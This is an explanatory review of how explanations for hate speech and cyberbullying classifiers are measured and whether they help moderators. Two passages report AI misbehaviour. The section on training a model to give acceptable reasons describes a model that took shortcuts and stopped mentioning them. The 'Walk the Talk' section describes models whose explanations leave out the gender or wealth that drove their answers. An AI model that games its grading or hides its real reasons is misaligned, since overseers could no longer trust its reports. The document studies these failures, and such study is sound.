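- Sufficiency is roughly the share in which the verdict stays hateful when the word remains and the program replaces others.

Here a high sufficiency means that the word is enough, the reverse of the score-drop measure above. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary but not sufficient for a good hate speech classifier. It is necessary because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. A sceptical developer can also read the replacement texts, though their quality was mixed and tended to get worse as the program filled more gaps.

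The researchers trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, labelled either for hate speech or for abuse in general. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, to compare their method with SHAP and LIME. The table shows the average values for "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, and how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims. Each classifier is named after its dataset's first author.

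| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

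SHAP gives the word "Muslims" almost the same value in the two classifiers trained on Founta's and Davidson's abuse labels, though one flags 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME gives the word a value just below zero in Davidson's hate classifier, which suggests that it played no part, yet this classifier also flags 78% of them.

The study has the same kinds of figures for "women", which makes twelve pairs of a classifier and a group. Across these pairs, the share of harmless sentences flagged correlates at 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP and 0.62 with LIME. SHAP and LIME correlate with each other at only 0.40. The sample is small, but a developer looking for the most biased classifier could get different answers from SHAP and LIME.

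The comparison favours sufficiency, though, because both sufficiency and the harmless test sentences measure what happens when "Muslims" appears among mostly harmless words. SHAP could be calculating its Shapley values correctly and still predict these errors less well, because a Shapley value combines how necessary a word is to the classifier's decision with how sufficient it is. The highlights would then accurately reflect a different quantity from the one the developer cares about.

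Necessity should also be interpreted differently for bullying. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for "women" and "Muslims", and it flagged 72% of hostile sentences about individuals, such as "You make me sick." HateCheck counts these flags as errors because the sentences don't attack a protected group. A cyberbullying classifier should often flag such sentences, so low necessity for group words would be a good sign.

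Rehman and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, which scores short runs of words, on the same four classifiers in each of three languages. Their method had better comprehensiveness in 10 of the 12 comparisons and better sufficiency in 9, but comprehensiveness never differed by more than 0.05. The classifier and the language mattered far more. With LIME, sufficiency was 0.73 for one classifier in Hindi and 0.06 for another in English. The Hindi classifier lost most of its confidence when it saw only the five highlighted words, so it must have depended heavily on how they combined with the rest.

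One of these comparisons shows that a more plausible explanation can be no more faithful. For a Hindi classifier called MuRIL, the new method's words matched human rationales much better than LIME's, with a token F1 of 0.418 against 0.312, but LIME did very slightly better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Moderators would probably still have preferred the new method's explanations.

Training on human rationales improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 12 cases, unlike in Mathew and colleagues' experiment with BERT. These scores may have improved even if the highlighting method didn't, because if training makes a classifier rely on fewer words, any reasonable method will pick them out more easily.

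The choice of arithmetic can change which method seems most faithful. A neural network represents a word with hundreds of numbers, each with its own attribution, and a developer has to combine these attributions into one value. Attributions of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, but the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.42. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) tested such choices on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two simpler gradient methods scored best on comprehensiveness when the methods explained the model's top score, but Integrated Gradients scored best when they explained the model's error. On sufficiency, no way of combining the numbers was consistently best. Most of the differences were small, so a platform shouldn't put much weight on a claim that its highlighter is the most faithful.

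### Concepts and slots

Researchers can test a concept more directly than a word, because they can switch it off inside the model without changing the message. In the clearest result on abusive language, Ranjbar and colleagues' deletion test with ModernBERT showed that "toxic" verdicts depended on the model's concepts. The test can't confirm that a concept labelled "threat" detects threats.

The evidence for sparse autoencoder features is mostly about the text GPT-2 and Gemma models write, not how a classifier flags messages. Calabrese and colleagues' slots need less testing because a fixed rule turns the filled slots into a verdict, so the only uncertain step is how the slots are filled.

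### Do written reasons mention what mattered?

Written reasons are harder to test because a sentence such as "this message excludes the recipient" doesn't mark any words to delete. Rehman and colleagues couldn't calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency even for word lists from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model, because the models, as prompted, returned verdicts without probabilities.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, change concepts instead of words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 runs, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. GPT-3.5 now preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

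The full test works like this:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest left alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers estimate how far the change shifts the answers, and how often the explanations present the concept as a reason.
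5. They check whether the concepts with the largest effects are also the ones that the explanations cite most.

In symbols, the effect of concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c'}$ is the question rewritten with value $c'$, $P(Y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a moderation model flags a message in 90% of runs, and in 50% after someone changes the recipient's apparent ethnicity. The effect is

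$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

If nothing changes, the effect is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals, so under the researchers' statistical model, each has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

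| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the models. The explanations seem somewhat faithful on average, but there are serious failures that the averages don't show. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's answers depended strongly on the men's wealth (an effect of 0.64) and hardly at all on what they were doing (0.03). Its explanations always cited what they were doing and never their wealth.

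On the original version of that question, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 nearly always answered that nobody could tell, explaining that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The situation was no clearer without that detail, so the mention of wealth must have led to the earlier answers. A moderation model might similarly pass a post as "ambiguous" because it is about a religious group. The moderator would read a sensible reason and not learn that the model would have flagged the same post if it were about someone else.

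These models are old, and none of the questions concerned moderation. The method also relies on GPT-4o to rewrite the questions, and GPT-4o sometimes did this badly. The method can miss the influence of concepts that usually occur together. Still, a platform could run the same test on its own policy and messages without access to the model's internals.

### Does the model stand by its reasons?

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) question the model about its explanation without changing the message. They first ask whether a text is toxic and why. They then show the model its list of reasons and ask whether it needs more, either from the text or from outside knowledge. Finally, they test the reasons separately. If the model called the text toxic, they ask whether each reason alone would justify that. If it called the text harmless,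 they leave out one reason at a time and ask whether the rest are enough.

Six metrics score the answers, using the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. For a single reason, sufficiency is

$$\text{RS}=w\,C\,(1-I)$$

where $C$ is the model's confidence in its answer, $I$ is high if the model adds confident new reasons that differ from its other ones, and $w$ is 1 if it calls the reason sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it calls it insufficient. A model that is 80% confident that a reason is enough, but adds new reasons with $I=0.4$, gets 0.48.

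The researchers tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five datasets of toxic text. The table shows three of the six averages for HateXplain. Support measures the confidence and relevance of the original reasons, and the last column measures whether the model treats every reason for calling a text harmless as necessary.

| Model | Support | Each reason sufficient | Each reason necessary |
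|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.611 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.562 | 0.372 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.702 | 0.115 | 0.073 |
| Ministral, 8B | 0.546 | 0.036 | 0.240 |

All four models gave fairly relevant reasons but did badly on questions about them. The largest Llama model was a partial exception, as it stood by its complete list in more than 90% of cases. The 8B Llama model said that it needed no further reasons for about 40% to 60% of texts, but supplied more at least 80% of the time. Ministral scored higher on necessity because it tended to call the reasons insufficient whatever its verdict. The two weakest models often ignored the question and repeated that the text was toxic. So some of the low scores reflect a failure to follow an unusual instruction rather than a false reason.

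The standard fits toxicity better than bullying. Mothilal and colleagues hold that one toxic element makes a text toxic, so any single reason should be enough. A good explanation of bullying might list a hostile message, two similar ones earlier in the week, and a group acting against one person. None of these would be enough alone, and a model would score lower under this standard if its explanations correctly reflected that.

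Parcalabescu and Frank make a more general criticism that applies to both tests. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), they argue that such tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Suppose a model flags "proud to be gay and going to prom" because of the word "gay" but writes that the post "mocks students who weren't invited". It could still get a high consistency score if its answers to follow-up questions matched that false reason. Mothilal and colleagues largely accept this limit. They say they study internal consistency and acknowledge that they have no correct answers to check their metrics against.

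The criticism is weaker against Matton and colleagues. Their test would catch the prom example, because replacing "gay" would change the verdict even though the explanation omitted it. This is evidence about what caused the decision, although it comes from outside the model. But the test can't show how the model used a concept. A mention of exclusion could affect two models' verdicts and appear in both explanations, even if one model had identified who was excluding whom and the other had only detected a phrase that often appears in abusive posts.

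### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

A model's reasons can also become less faithful when developers train it to avoid bad ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

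Solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common, even though words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning. If 100 shortcuts grew to 126, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, these words stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

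A platform could easily apply the same pressure to a moderation model. Suppose a model writes "flagged because the post contains the word 'gay'", and reviewers mark this down as an unacceptable reason. Further training might stop the model from relying on the word, or it might only stop the model from mentioning it. In the second case, the false flags continue and moderators no longer see the explanation that would have revealed their cause. Nghiem and colleagues' SMARTER method has a milder form of this risk, since it rewards explanations for arriving at the correct label, whether or not they describe what produced it.

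OpenAI avoided this pressure with gpt-oss-safeguard by not training the model's reasoning to meet any standard. Google's finding comes from one small run, and no equivalent appears to have been published for moderation models. A platform that wants to train its model's explanations could apply Matton and colleagues' test before and after training. If replacing "gay" still changes the verdict as often, but the explanations mention the word less, the training has hidden the fault without fixing it.

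## Can an explanation of a message show that it is bullying?

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still not show whether a message is bullying. To decide that, the moderator has to judge repetition, intent and imbalance of power, which mostly depend on who is writing to whom and what happened before.

A girl texts "you whale" to a close friend who has just finished a whole pizza, and the friend answers "guilty lol". A pupil at another school receives the same two words from a classmate, the twentieth such message a group has sent her this week. A classifier that receives only the text gives both messages the score from the earlier example, 0.75, and Shapley's method gives "you" 0.325 and "whale" 0.375 in each. The highlights are correct both times, but they don't help the moderator tell the joke from the bullying.

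The best score such a classifier can give is an average over the settings in which people send the message:

$$\Pr(\text{bullying}\mid x)=\sum_c \Pr(c\mid x)\,\Pr(\text{bullying}\mid x,c)$$

where $x$ is the message and $c$ the setting. If 75% of "you whale" messages belong to a campaign against someone and 25% are jokes, a well-calibrated score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. That is right on average but wrong for both girls, since one message should score 0 and the other 1. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the classifier does the same calculation both times. Concepts, slots and written reasons have the same limit if they are based on the text alone. "This message insults the recipient's weight" is true of both messages. A platform could at least tell moderators which inputs the classifier had, for example that it didn't check any earlier messages.

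### Labelling the criteria separately

Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter tried to make the missing criteria measurable in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*. They started with 280,301 English tweets that mentioned another user, and kept 9,803 that an existing classifier considered aggressive. Crowdworkers who had passed a short quiz read each tweet in its thread, along with up to 15 recent tweets in which the author had mentioned others in the thread. Three people judged each tweet on five criteria:

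- **Aggression:** at least one phrase could be called insulting, threatening, hostile or similar, whatever the author meant by it.
- **Repetition:** the target has received at least two aggressive messages, from the author or from others in the thread.
- **Harmful intent:** the author wanted to distress the target or damage their image, and the target doesn't respond as if to a joke.
- **Visibility:** someone other than the target has liked, shared or answered one of the author's messages.
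- **Power:** there is strong evidence that the author, or the target, is the more powerful of the two.

After removing tweets with missing threads or unidentifiable targets, the researchers had 5,537 left. They trained a separate logistic regression for each criterion. One version of each regression used only features of the text, such as word sequences and sentiment. Another also used the two accounts' followers, how often each had mentioned the other, how similar their past posts were, and how many people in the thread had posted something aggressive. Agreement again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

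| Criterion | Tweets that met it | Agreement | F1, text only | F1, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 74.8% | 0.23 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Repetition | 6.6% | 0.18 | 9.4% | 28.7% |
| Harmful intent | 16.1% | 0.42 | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Visibility | 30.1% | 0.51 | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| Author more powerful | 3.1% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| Target more powerful | 34.3% | 0.37 | 47.0% | 73.9% |

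The text was almost enough to predict aggression, but it predicted everything else poorly. Social features helped, but the models still did worst at predicting whether the author is more powerful than the target, as the usual definition of bullying requires. They were much better at recognising a more powerful target, probably because celebrities have many followers, but abuse aimed at a celebrity usually lacks the imbalance that the definition requires.

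People also found these judgements hard, even with the thread in front of them. Crowdworkers agreed only slightly more than chance on the "more powerful author" label, and an explanation of that label can hardly be more reliable than the label itself. Ziems and colleagues also asked the crowdworkers whether each tweet was cyberbullying. Their answers correlated at 0.68 with harmful intent, 0.27 with repetition and −0.02 with the author's power. The paper gives the share of tweets that a majority called cyberbullying as 10.5% in one place and 0.7% in another. By either figure, most of the aggressive tweets weren't bullying.

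Some of the social features would make good explanations. People who sent harmful tweets tended to address the target repeatedly and get few replies, so a moderator could read "this sender has written to the recipient 14 times and had one answer" and check it. The repetition model, however, gave its largest weights to words, although the criterion is a count of messages. A faithful explanation of a "repeated" verdict would therefore consist mostly of words that tend to occur in long quarrels, and a platform would do better to show the message count.

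### Models that read a whole session

Other researchers train one model on a post and all its comments. In 2019, Cheng, Guo and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Cyberbullying Detection on the Instagram Social Network*, introduced a model called HANCD that builds up its verdict in stages:

1. A network reads the words of each comment in both directions and combines them into one list of numbers, using attention weights.
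2. The program adds the time since the previous comment.
3. A second network reads the comments in order and combines them into a list for the whole session, using a second set of attention weights.
4. The model adds information such as likes and followers, and computes the probability of bullying.

The two sets of weights appear in

$$c_i=\sum_t \alpha_{it}\,s_{it},\qquad v=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_i$$

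where $s_{it}$ represents word $t$ of comment $i$, $\alpha_{it}$ is that word's weight, and $c_i$ is the resulting comment. The second network turns $c_i$ and the time gap into $s_i$, which also carries information from neighbouring comments. $\alpha_i$ is the comment's weight and $v$ the session. During training the model also has to predict the time gaps, because comments in bullying sessions tend to follow each other quickly.

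The data were 2,218 Instagram sessions, 678 of them labelled as bullying, with an average of 71 comments per session. A follow-up, *Modeling Temporal Patterns of Cyberbullying Detection with Hierarchical Attention Networks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2021), averaged the results over ten runs. HANCD's F1 was 0.778. A similar network without the timing reached 0.734, and a standard classifier that only counted the words in the session reached 0.728. Timing therefore seems to help, but word counts alone came within 0.05 of HANCD's F1.

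HANCD can highlight important comments and the important words within them. The 2021 paper shows this for four sessions, with the comments shaded blue and the words red. In the bullying sessions, the red words were mostly insults. Only the researchers judged these displays. The shading also leaves out the time gaps between comments, which were the model's main evidence of repetition, so a moderator would see which comments were nasty but not that they arrived within ten minutes.

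HENIN, which Chen and Li (2020), in *HENIN*, designed specifically to explain cyberbullying verdicts, adds links between sessions. Its comment encoder resembles HANCD's two levels of attention. A second part, called co-attention, compares the post with its comments, so that a comment can gain weight because of what it responds to. Two further networks connect sessions in which the same users take part and posts that use similar words. In symbols,

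$$L=\tanh(C^{\top}W_lP),\qquad \hat{y}=\sigma\bigl([\hat{p},\hat{c},s,r_{ss},r_{pp}]\,W_f+b_f\bigr)$$

$P$ and $C$ represent the post's words and the comments, and $L$ contains a score for how strongly each word is related to each comment. The model uses $L$ to compute weighted averages of the post's words, $\hat{p}$, and of the comments, $\hat{c}$. The encoder produces $s$, and $r_{ss}$ and $r_{pp}$ come from the links between sessions and between posts. The model learns $W_l$, $W_f$ and $b_f$. Its output, $\hat{y}$, is the probability of bullying.

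HENIN had an F1 of 0.838 on Instagram sessions and 0.676 on sessions from Vine, a former app for very short videos. The best rival model scored 0.805 and 0.636. Removing the links lowered F1 more than removing any other part, by about 14% on Instagram and 31% on Vine.

Chen and Li had people check the explanations, which is unusual in this field. Three experts rated every comment in ten Vine sessions on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant "highly explainable (highly malicious)". Chen and Li then compared these ratings with the ten comments that HENIN weighted most. HENIN's average precision was 0.51, compared with 0.41 for a simpler attention model, and it did better in six of the ten sessions.

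That result is modest, because the sessions had 20 to 50 comments. If precision means overlap with the experts' own top ten, ten comments picked at random would score between 0.2 and 0.5. The scale also measures how well the ranking finds malicious comments, not evidence of repetition or power. And the ranking comes from the comment encoder alone, so it leaves out the links that mattered most to accuracy. If HENIN flags a session partly because the same users took part in other bullying sessions, the moderator won't see that. This omission is important because taking part in another session is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

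### Images, in-jokes, coded language and group attacks

HENIN uses the post's text but not its video, although a comment on a Vine clip may make no sense without the video. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* describes XBully, which also handles images. It combines text, pictures and users into one network and learns a list of numbers for each node. Those numbers may improve detection, but a moderator can't learn from them what in the picture was humiliating.

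In-jokes cause the opposite problem, since all the visible evidence suggests abuse. Ziems and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a thread of two friends swearing at each other as an example of what not to label as bullying. They also found that aggressive messages were less often harmful between people whose past posts were similar. A moderator could treat similar posts as a hint that a message is harmless, but classmates who bully each other may also post about the same things.

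When a message uses coded language, highlighting the right words may not help a moderator. One comment in *SCCD*, the Chinese dataset of sessions, jokes that people from Henan can't walk past a manhole cover. A moderator who doesn't know the stereotype that people from Henan steal manhole covers would learn nothing from seeing "manhole cover" highlighted. About 12% of the dataset's bullying comments are implicit. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 individual YouTube comments and found that all three struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. These models are now old, but newer ones still can't interpret a nickname that only one school class uses.

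In a group attack, the moderator has to work out who is on which side. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) assigns each comment a role, such as bully, bully's assistant, victim or defender, and some victims and defenders are aggressive too. The annotators' votes on the role tied for 14,117 of 35,364 comments, or 40%. A highlighter can easily get the sides wrong. In a session that Chen and Li present as a success, the comment HENIN ranked highest threatens to kill a man for hitting a woman, but its writer may have been defending someone.

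### Giving a language model the conversation

A language model can read earlier messages without a specially designed network, and could in principle say what they show. The closest test to real bullying is by Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*. They used Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had been bullied online or were at risk of suicide. Llama 4 Scout read each message with the 50 before it, and gave a label and a brief reason. If it found harassment, a second prompt gave it the conversation and the first reason, and told it to reconsider more cautiously. These are the results for 7,525 messages, 40 of which people had labelled as harassment:

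| System | Harassment caught | False alarms | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with 50 earlier messages | 24 | 109 | 18% | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of 30 trained classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% | 0.23 |
| toxic-bert, single messages | 13 | 135 | 9% | 0.14 |

Llama did best, but this doesn't show that the context was responsible, because Llama is also much larger than toxic-bert and the researchers don't report how it did on single messages. They refined the prompts over dozens of rounds using the same labelled messages, which probably inflates the result. The labels are uncertain too. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but nearly all messages were harmless, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.112. The definition they used covers any interpersonal aggression and doesn't require repetition or a power imbalance.

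In *SCCD*, GPT-4o received only a Weibo post and its five most-liked comments, because the researchers considered it too expensive to send every comment. Five comments reveal little about repetition, but a model could do well on this task without recognising it. In the dataset, 39% of comments in bullying sessions are bullying, against 2.8% in other sessions. If the five comments were a random sample, a program that flagged any session with at least one bullying comment among them would catch about 92% of the bullying sessions and wrongly flag about 13% of the others. It would classify 89% of sessions correctly without using any information about who wrote to whom or how often.

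Studies have found mixed results on whether context helps detect hate speech. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which general context made no difference or made detection worse.

More worrying evidence comes from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which compared language models' toxicity labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you", and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so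 toxicity appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, while it falls slightly under the crowd's.

Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. The crowd had judged each comment alone, so some of Haiku's extra flags might have been right. But Yue and Vance also looked at how much more often a reply is toxic when the comment above it is toxic. Seeing the earlier comment raised this ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 for human raters but lowered it for every language model tested.

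A model that treats "you" as hostile could flag a friendly exchange and then describe it as a pattern of repeated attacks.

None of these studies tested whether context improved the reasons the models gave. Lu and colleagues had Llama write a reason for every verdict and used these reasons to find errors and revise the prompts, but didn't have anyone rate them. It therefore isn't known how often a model that reads 50 messages correctly reports who started a quarrel or how many insults were sent.

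A fixed window can also cut off the evidence. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divides chats into conversations of 50 lines, partly because language models tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs. But in a busy class chat, 50 lines may cover only one afternoon, which would leave out the other nineteen messages to the pupil.

### Can moderators look up the context themselves?

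Supporters of simple highlights can reply that an explanation doesn't have to contain everything the moderator needs. The classifier finds a hostile message, the highlight shows why it scored highly, and the moderator opens the conversation to see whether the message is a joke. Most of the Reddit moderators that Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed already leave the queue to do this. People can also tell more easily than a classifier that two pupils are friends.

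But this takes time. Ziems and colleagues' crowdworkers spent a median of 61 seconds on a thread. At that pace, the 28,800 flags in the earlier example would take 488 hours, compared with 32 hours at four seconds each. Highlights don't show which flags depend on context, and a moderator who can check only one flag in ten needs to know that.

The context may also have disappeared. By the time Ziems and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, about 30% of the aggressive tweets were no longer accessible, because someone had removed them or Twitter had locked or suspended the account. A platform can keep deleted posts for its own reviewers, but volunteers and teachers usually can't retrieve them.

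Private messages are the hardest case. Lu and colleagues could study them only because the adolescents agreed to donate them, and software removed names and other identifying details before the researchers read anything. A moderator who opens the previous 50 messages in a real chat may read about someone's health, family or sexuality, including messages from people nobody has accused of anything. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company can't read it unless someone in it reports the messages.

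A platform could reduce the intrusion by showing a summary first: "seven people have sent this user 20 flagged messages since Monday, and she has answered one." The moderator would open the messages only if the pattern looked serious. This would separate the two cases of "you whale" better than highlighting the words, if the classifier had flagged the earlier messages correctly. But the platform would have to track who writes to whom, and the summary wouldn't cover what happens on other apps or at school. A teacher may know that a girl has no friends in the class, but may have only the screenshot she chose to hand in.

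## Do explanations improve moderators' decisions and justify trust?

An explanation might still help a moderator who has only a screenshot make better decisions. Kath and colleagues write that the main purpose of explanations in abuse detection is to help moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. An explanation can do one of these without the others. It can also make moderators trust a classifier more without helping them notice when it's wrong.

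### How accuracy can rise while moderators catch fewer errors

Suppose a classifier flags 100 messages and is right about 80 of them. Moderators who see only the flags agree with 85. When the platform adds explanations, they agree with 95:

| | Flags only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 68 | 76 |
| Right flags rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 3 | 1 |
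| Correct decisions | 71 | 77 |

A platform could report the six-point rise in accuracy as a success, even though the moderators now catch one of the classifier's 20 mistakes instead of three. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every flag unread, and the explanations improved their accuracy only by bringing them closer to accepting every flag.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, distinguishes overreliance from under-reliance, which is ignoring a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly. In the example, overreliance rises from 17 of the 20 wrong flags to 19, and under-reliance falls from 12 of the 80 right flags to 4. In general,

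$$\text{share of correct decisions}=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W)$$

where $p$ is the share of flags that are right, $a_R$ is how often moderators accept a right flag, and $a_W$ is how often they accept a wrong one. Both rates are 0.85 without explanations and 0.95 with them. The gap between them, $a_R-a_W$, measures how well moderators tell right flags from wrong ones, and it's zero in both cases.

If explanations raise both rates equally, accuracy improves only when more than half the flags are right. In the earlier example of a million messages, where about 31% of the flags were right, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from about 37% to 33%. A company could therefore find that explanations improve decisions on a queue of mostly correct flags, then sell the system to a school where most flags are wrong and the explanations make decisions worse.

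More agreement can be beneficial. In the table, explanations help moderators avoid dismissing eight cases of bullying but lead to two more wrongful removals. The benefit outweighs the harm unless a wrongful removal does more than four times as much harm as a missed case. To make this comparison, a platform needs to know $a_W$, which it can measure by slipping flags with known answers into the queue.

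Asking people whether they like the explanations can't replace that test. *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Wright, 2022) summarises a project in which Meske and Bunde designed a hate speech interface with explanations. Nearly 200 participants rated an early version for usefulness and ease of use, and most practitioners found the final version useful. These findings are helpful to know before building such an interface, but a moderator may find an explanation useful even when it's wrong.

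### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Most experiments on explanations use crowdworkers, but Calabrese and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions: the post alone, the post with the text of the policy rule it supposedly broke, and the post with coloured tags marking parts of it as, for example, the target or a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and rotated the posts between them so that no condition had easier posts.

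The posts and their human-made tags came from PLEAD, the hate speech dataset with tagged slots. The researchers added errors to imitate a fairly good model. In each condition, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations. Another 10% were harmless but had explanations that made them look like violations, and the last 10% were hateful but had wrong explanations. For example, one post called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", but its false tags gave the target as the writer's trans boyfriend. So 20% of the explanations were wrong, but only 10% of the verdicts were.

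| | Policy text | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Said they used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored them | 3 | 2 |

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. At that pace, the 28,800 flags in the earlier example would take 145 hours to review, and tags would save nearly 11 of them. The policy text saved no time, probably because these moderators already knew the rules. In a later survey, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, 8% preferred the policy text and 8% had no preference.

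All three moderators who were slower with tags had seen that condition first. About half of the 25 said the posts differed from the ones they usually review, so the three may have needed time to get used to the posts. The time saving could be somewhat larger for moderators working on familiar content.

Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation. Without explanations, it ranged from 73% to 92% across moderators. Accuracy also stayed about the same on the harmless posts with false tags and on the hateful posts with wrong ones. Each moderator judged 80 posts of each kind per condition, so a large rise in overreliance would probably have shown up. This is the best evidence that professionals can use imperfect explanations without being misled.

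This result comes from favourable conditions, though. Nine in ten posts in the study broke the rules, whereas most flags in a real queue may be wrong. The researchers had also told the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and the moderators could check every tag by reading the post. In cyberbullying, a tag such as "repeated" or "more powerful sender" would depend on messages outside the post.

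Some moderators criticised errors in the tags, and some said they still had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted words. In their regular work, the moderators were most often unsure because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. Labelling a slang word as a "target" doesn't explain what it means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for difficult posts, which they think could improve accuracy but not speed.

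### Crowdworkers with tags from a model

Carvallo and colleagues tested tags from a model trained on GPT-4o's annotations. They recruited 100 crowdworkers through Clickworker, and each judged about 63 posts from a collection of implicit hate speech. They call these participants moderators, but the only experienced moderators involved were five who helped select the posts. A post was included if at least four of them agreed on it.

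Participants saw intent tags (such as threat or derogation), tags for the groups mentioned, the classifier's confidence score, or no help. As a check, the researchers also tested random versions of the tags and scores. Participants rated how helpful the tags were and how confident the classifier seemed, both from 1 to 5.

| Help shown | Participants' accuracy | Time per post | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
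| None | 67% | 27.0 s | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 s | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 s | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 s | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 s | 2.54 |
| Confidence score | 71% | 31.8 s | 3.08 |
| Random confidence score | 67% | 33.7 s | 3.12 |

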